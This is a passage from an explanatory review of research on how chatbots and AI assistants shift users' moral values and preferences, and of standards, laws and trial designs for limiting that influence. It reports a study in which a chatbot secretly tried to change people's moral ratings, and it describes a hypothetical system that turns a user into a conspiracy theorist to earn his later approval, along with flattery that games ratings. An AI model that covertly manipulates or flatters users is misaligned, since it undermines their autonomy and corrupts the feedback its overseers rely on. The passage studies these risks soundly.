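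Moral judgments can also shift under deliberate pressure. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and talked about unrelated things with another chatbot. Forty-seven returned about two weeks later.

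| Average rating (9 = extremely immoral) | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the attempt. But the ratings in the first two rows would drift towards the middle even without any persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one next time. The chatbot argued in the same direction as this drift, for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. The control ratings started near the middle, so they would hardly drift. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled out drift as the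 explanation, but choosing the direction of the argument at random would have been more convincing.

Participants also rated the same acts each time, so the study shows a lasting change of opinion about those acts, but not that they judged new cases differently. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders changed inconsistently. A person might rate the manager more leniently without changing her values, because the chatbot convinced her that relatives are often good hires.

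### What lasts, what fades and what nobody has tested

| Effect | Time between the exposure and the last measurement | Still there? |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on ambition (Rahman and colleagues) | one short task | no |
| Chatbot's choice of words (Yakura and colleagues) | three minutes | yes |
| Moral ratings (Teng and colleagues) | two weeks | yes |
| Less loneliness after a break from AI (Zhao and colleagues) | two weeks | yes |
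| More positive view of social media (Velez and colleagues) | three weeks | about 60% of it |
| Lower satisfaction with other people (Ibrahim and colleagues) | none | unknown |
| Wish for AI companionship (Kirk and colleagues) | none | unknown |

In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which praised social media to some users and gave others a balanced account. The praise shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first and by 0.10 three weeks later.

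The two opinions that lasted for weeks were each about a specific question that the chatbot had argued over. People can remember an argument and find it just as convincing when the same question comes up again. The shift towards ambition came from what people happened to be thinking about, not from an argument, and it disappeared when they started thinking about something else. With so few studies this is a guess, but it would explain why the most general change was also the shortest-lived.

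Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations lower in the two-week group, perhaps because people kept up the contacts they had renewed. The group also reported using AI less than the control group did, although their ChatGPT records showed no significant difference. However, about 24% of the two-week group and 34% of the one-day group did not answer the follow-up survey. If the control group lost more of its contented members, the difference in loneliness would exaggerate the benefit.

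None of these experiments lasted longer than three months. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which ran for three weeks, notes that earlier ones had lasted between three and five weeks. The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have less contact with people and lower well-being. But people may turn to a chatbot because they are losing touch with their friends, and nearly two-thirds of the original group were missing from the second survey.

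No experiment has tested whether small temporary shifts add up. In the study of value priorities, the margin of error in the last round was roughly ±0.26 points, judging from the published figures, so a permanent shift of 0.01 points per conversation would have been too small to detect. If these shifts accumulated, someone who had such a conversation every day would move by 0.4 points in forty days, as much as the whole temporary effect.

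To find out, researchers would have to assign people to different chatbots for a year and then measure their values after a few weeks without chatbots. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per group. If only 37% stayed to the end, as in the Character.AI survey, each group would need to start with about 4,200. That is a large sample for a university study but a tiny fraction of any major chatbot's users.

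## What the evidence implies for judging and limiting AI influence

An AI assistant that changes what its users want also changes the standard they judge it by. Suppose Clara uses an assistant every day for a year, mostly to plan her work, and over that year her first priority shifts from her family to her career. She is pleased with the assistant because it helped her win a promotion with long hours. Her satisfaction doesn't show that it served her well, since a year earlier she would have seen the same promotion as a loss.

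No experiment has shown an assistant changing anyone that much, and the shift in value priorities after a ten-minute chat faded within one short task. But developers and regulators can't say how much influence is too much until they decide which of Clara's preferences should count.

### The same problem in economics

Welfare economics usually ranks policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. That works only if the preferences stay the same whichever policy the government picks. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares endogenous preferences, which policies can change, to a measuring rod that changes along with the thing it measures.

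The figures below show how much Clara values each of two lives, in arbitrary units. Even without the assistant, she would have changed a little over the year.

| | Family first | Career first |
|---|---|---|
| Before she uses the assistant | 10 | 6 |
| After a year with it | 5 | 14 |
| After the same year without it | 9 | 7 |

Clara ends the year preferring the career if she uses the assistant, and the family if she doesn't. She gets what she wants either way, so preference satisfaction alone can't show which year was better for her. Comparing the 14 with the 9 would favour the assistant, but only because it made her want something intensely.

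Economists have suggested several solutions. One is to measure happiness instead, but people may change how they use a happiness scale, and many care about other things too. Another is to correct people's choices for mistakes and satisfy their "true" preferences, which assumes that people have fixed true preferences. Robert Sugden would judge an economy by the opportunities it gives people, whatever they choose. But the assistant may have left Clara with as many opportunities as before and changed only how she ranks them.

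### Her earlier preferences

The year made Clara's life worse, judged by the preferences she started with (6 against 10). But an assistant that always followed a user's first preferences could trap the user in them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on what he approved of at the start would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

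An AI assistant that follows a person's original preferences can still influence what they want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant serving his original ambition would make him a poet and then keep him one against his new wishes.

An AI assistant can't have produced the preferences a new user already has, which is a reason to give those earlier preferences weight. They also deserve more weight when they change only briefly. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows that, once logged on, he will want thirty. Few people would object to him installing an app that logs him off after five, because he will soon have his old preferences back.

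That case resembles the brief shift towards ambition after a chat with an AI. If Clara's priorities will return to normal in an hour, she can wait until tomorrow to answer the job offer. But waiting won't reverse a lasting change, and Pettigrew sees no clear reason why the past should constrain later decisions so tightly.

### Her later preferences

Clara now prefers her new life by 14 to 5, and overruling her would mean telling an adult that she is wrong about her own life. She is the one who has to live it, and she now knows from experience what the job is like, which she could only guess a year ago.

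But an assistant could earn this approval by changing the person who gives it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate that at first, but afterwards he would want more conspiracy videos. If only his final opinion counts, the system does best by changing him. They think that training chatbots on people's ratings has a similar weakness, because people rate a chatbot after it has had a chance to flatter or mislead them.

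Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, makes the same objection to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that favour one option without removing the others. Under this test, a nudge is acceptable if the person would approve of it afterwards, given full information and freedom from errors of reasoning. Pettigrew's objection is that if the nudge has changed the person's values, better reasoning won't restore the old ones.

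In one of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at about forty. The risk disappears if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad she had that one rather than another, but her future gladness is a bad reason not to wait.

### Agreement between the two

It seems safer to require that a person approve of a change both before and after it happens. The change in Clara fails that test because she would have rejected it at the start. Carroll and colleagues propose an even stricter version, in which having the system must be at least as good as not having it according to every set of preferences the system could produce. They admit that this may rule out everything except doing nothing. Bob's case illustrates the difficulty, since his two possible sets of preferences conflict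 on every conspiracy video.

Approval both before and after a change can also be too weak a test. Pettigrew describes someone who assigns a value of 128 to becoming a parent and 120 to staying childless. If she became a parent, she would value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. She would prefer parenthood both before and after, but becoming a parent would replace a life she values at 120 with one she would value at 12. An AI assistant could do something similar by making its user less satisfied with everyone she knows while leaving her glad to have the assistant.

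In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a collection of past, present and future selves, each with its own values, and proposes making decisions by averaging those values. In this account, the decision-maker should give every self at least some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, but may give less to selves she hardly recognises.

Suppose that Clara's future self gets a share w of the weight and her present self gets the rest. Each life is then worth

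career first: 6(1 − w) + 14w = 6 + 8w

family first: 10(1 − w) + 9w = 10 − w

The career scores higher if w is more than 4/9 (about 44%). With equal weights, the year with the assistant was slightly better for her (10 against 9.5). If she gives her present self three times as much weight as her future self, it was worse (8 against 9.75).

The method therefore depends on weights that Clara may never have thought about. Pettigrew replies that pension policy has the same problem, since governments must guess how much people care about their retired selves. Governments can base that guess on what people say and on their past choices.

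Intense preferences are harder for the method to handle. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. Adoption then has the higher average value if the future self gets more than 1/30 of the weight. Pettigrew accepts that result for parents. For a commercial assistant, it would make any change acceptable if the company could make users want the result badly enough. Clara could discount preferences that the assistant had produced, but then the weights would depend on how she acquired her preferences, which averaging leaves out.

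### The year she would have had without it

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with and without a system. Without the assistant, Clara would have ended the year valuing the family life at 9 and the career at 7. Judged by those preferences, the assistant made her life worse. Unlike a comparison with her old preferences, this one accounts for how she would have changed over the year anyway.

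But life without the assistant isn't always a good standard. Someone who would otherwise have stayed addicted to gambling is better off if an assistant changes that. The comparison is also hard to define once everyone uses AI, because even if Clara had no assistant, her colleagues would.

These objections apply to using the comparison to judge whether the assistant's influence was good. The comparison can still measure how much the assistant changed her, which researchers can estimate with an ordinary control group.

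### How the change came about

Another approach is to judge how people's values change rather than what they become. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann suggests judging legitimacy by how much people direct a change themselves and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

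In one of Ammann's examples, a man finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts until he loves it. Another person comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Only the first change is clearly legitimate. A third person's video feed gradually fills with jazz until he is obsessed with it, and his case falls in between.

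Clara's case would depend on whether she noticed the change and felt able to resist it. However, people can still follow an arbitrary influence when they have a chance to reconsider. In a 2013 study, Scott Halpern and colleagues gave seriously ill patients forms about their future care. When the form had comfort care already ticked, 77% chose it. When it had life extension ticked, only 43% chose comfort care. The researchers then explained the pre-ticked choices to the patients and let them choose again, but only two of 132 changed their answers. Some may have found both options acceptable, but the explanation didn't undo the effect of the form.

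Asking Clara whether she wants to be so ambitious may not help either. Pettigrew points out that when people's preferences change, their preferences about those preferences often change too. Clara may have come to admire ambition as well as feel it.

The process still matters because other people can examine it without deciding whether careers or families are better. Nobody forms preferences free of influence, so legitimacy has to be a matter of degree. Von Weizsäcker suggests accepting preferences formed under several competing influences and distrusting those formed under a monopoly. By that standard, Clara's new priorities are easier to accept if she also discussed the promotion with her partner and friends. If she had stopped asking them because the assistant was quicker, balanced advice from the assistant wouldn't fully make up for losing theirs.

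Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for AI systems and found that each either encouraged harmful influence or made the system too cautious. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. For developers, this suggests using the standards together. They can use a control group to measure how much the assistant changed people, and compare people's opinions of the change before and after it to see whether they differ. Where they differ, how the change came about is the best guide to whether it is acceptable.

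### Limits on how far an assistant may move people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that an assistant should serve its user's well-being within five limits on how it may change her. It should

- avoid creating lasting conflict between her immediate wants, her goals and her deeper values,
- leave her with a life she still approves of at the end of the period,
- keep her preferences within a set distance of where they would otherwise have been,
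- avoid making worse any factual errors that shape what she wants, and
- keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants.

Kanwal and Tran illustrate the first limit with Clara, who works to support her family but starts working so much that family life suffers. They suggest she could restore harmony by changing her goal of earning more. But the formula measures only how much conflict there is, so she would also satisfy it if she stopped caring about her family.

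The third limit is the easiest to test. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between a person's expected preferences with the assistant and under some baseline. The rule is then

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is a total budget, and δ is meant to prevent sudden changes. Suppose B is 0.6 standard deviations, δ is 0.1, and measurements are monthly. If the assistant raises the importance Clara gives to her career by 0.05 in the first month and the difference persists, it uses up the budget after twelve months and breaks the rule in the thirteenth, although nothing has changed since the first. A welcome and lasting improvement would also break the rule.

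The second condition doesn't work as intended either. It limits the size of the difference, not how quickly it develops, so a jump of 0.1 in one day would pass. If a company applied the formula to the average of all its users, it could also miss changes in opposite directions, since an assistant that made half of them more devoted to work and the other half less devoted might show no difference.

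Companies could fix these faults by limiting the change between measurements and reporting how many people moved each way. Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an AI tutor's influence might be compared with a human tutor's. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They do not specify the numerical limits, but they argue that requirements should be stricter for systems that are persistent, personalized or highly influential.

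### Why not keep people's values as they are

People often have good reasons to change what they value. If a company tried to avoid the problem by training its assistant to preserve its users' current values, the assistant could obstruct those changes. A system that preserved the values Americans held in 1968 would have preserved a taboo on premarital sex that some of them later chose to drop. An assistant that suggests hobbies based only on what a user already likes might keep her from finding something new.

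Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this risk. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind. In their model, society's norms move, people gradually adapt to them, and each person's assistant pulls her back towards its picture of her past values. If norms move steadily, she trails behind them by

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here v is how fast norms move, w is how fast she adapts on her own, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of her.

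If v is 0.002 and w is 0.05, she lags by 0.04 units without an assistant. An assistant with a pull (α) and an update rate (λ) of 0.1 each doubles the lag to 0.08. If the pull is 0.4 instead, the lag grows to 0.20. If the pull stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates four times as fast, the lag is 0.05.

She may not notice, because the gap between her values and the assistant's picture of them is v / λ, or 0.02 in the first two cases, however hard the assistant pulls. The assistant seems to understand her well while both of them fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and in their model flattery makes it harder to escape.

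They also consider institutions that follow public opinion. If institutions respond to people as fast as people adapt on their own, norms move at half the speed that outside events alone would produce. Adding the assistant with α and λ at 0.1 reduces this to a third.

These results depend on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past. In the experiment on value priorities, three chatbots instead moved people in much the same direction, towards ambition. The model also treats society's current norms as the right target. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people would be better off lagging behind if society were abandoning human rights.

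That limits the proposed remedy, which is to weaken the pull and speed up the updating when a user falls behind. To do this, an assistant needs some measure of the values the user should be catching up with. A more modest version would let users see and edit what the assistant has recorded about their priorities, and have the assistant occasionally ask them whether the record is still accurate.

### What a trial should include

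A trial of an assistant's effect on values needs at least four groups. Researchers should randomly assign people who have never used the assistant to get it or go without, and people who have used it for a year or more to keep it or stop. Both comparisons are needed because taking the assistant away may not undo its effects, just as turning off the ranked feed did not undo its effects in the X experiment.

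Detecting a single effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,570 people per group. Detecting a difference of that size between the effects in new and established users takes twice as many per group, because each effect has its own margin of error. With four groups, that is about 12,600 people, before allowing for dropouts.

The right control group depends on the question. Comparing users with people who have no assistant shows the effect of having one at all. Comparing them with people whose assistant has no memory, or a less flattering tone, shows the effect of that feature. The second comparison is more useful to a developer deciding whether to keep the feature, and people in its control group have less reason to leave the study.

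After the trial period, everyone should go without the assistant for a few weeks before researchers measure their values again. The break has to be the same for all groups because giving up AI can itself have effects. Another survey several months later would show whether any difference between the groups lasts.

Researchers should also ask participants at the start which changes they would welcome. Clara might say that she would like to become more ambitious but wouldn't want to see less of her children. At the end, researchers could ask whether she noticed a change, whether she approves of it and whom else she consulted.

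### Who holds the data

AI companies control most of what such a trial needs. They can assign versions of an assistant at random, and they have records of who used each version and how. But usage records don't show what people value, and a company may not want to discover or publish an effect that makes its product look harmful.

Outside researchers have worked around this by building their own chatbots, installing browser extensions or paying people to stop using AI. These methods become expensive in year-long trials with thousands of people. It would be better for the company to assign the versions and for an independent group to run the surveys and link the answers to the assignments. That way, the company wouldn't see anyone's answers and the researchers wouldn't need to see anyone's conversations. Both sides would have to agree beforehand to publish the result.

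### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

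The first ban applies to systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and according to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm. A system can therefore break the law through an unintended effect, but only if a prohibited technique causes it. The ban probably wouldn't cover Clara's assistant if it had given her ordinary, accurate help with her work. It would also be hard to prove that a gradual change in her priorities was a significant harm, since she approves of it.

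The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including those from their algorithms. These obligations cover foreseeable harm to elections, public debate, fundamental rights and people's physical and mental well-being, whether or not the harm is intended. A feed that shifted political opinions could therefore fall within them. They would be harder to apply to a change in how people rank work and family, unless it harmed their well-being.

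This law also gives approved researchers a way to get data on such risks from the largest platforms. But it doesn't require companies to run experiments for them, and existing records can't replace random assignment. The law covers an AI assistant only if the assistant counts as a platform or search engine.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model should not flatter users or steer them in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Clara's assistant could follow both rules and still change what she values as a side effect.

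The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. It warns that a system talking to so many people could make their views more alike, and it accepts reliance on Claude only where the user would endorse it on reflection. The last rule has the same weakness as any test based on later preferences, since a person who has come to depend on an assistant may sincerely endorse depending on it.

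Written principles can also have side effects. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model by adding a set of values, chosen by the developer, towards which every assistant pulls its user. Differences between communities then shrink, even if the communities have little contact with each other.

Rules like these mainly tell a model how to behave in a conversation. If a thousand reasonable answers about work together made Clara care less about her family, every one of them might have followed the rules. The company could detect the change only by comparing her and many other users with similar people who had not received those answers.
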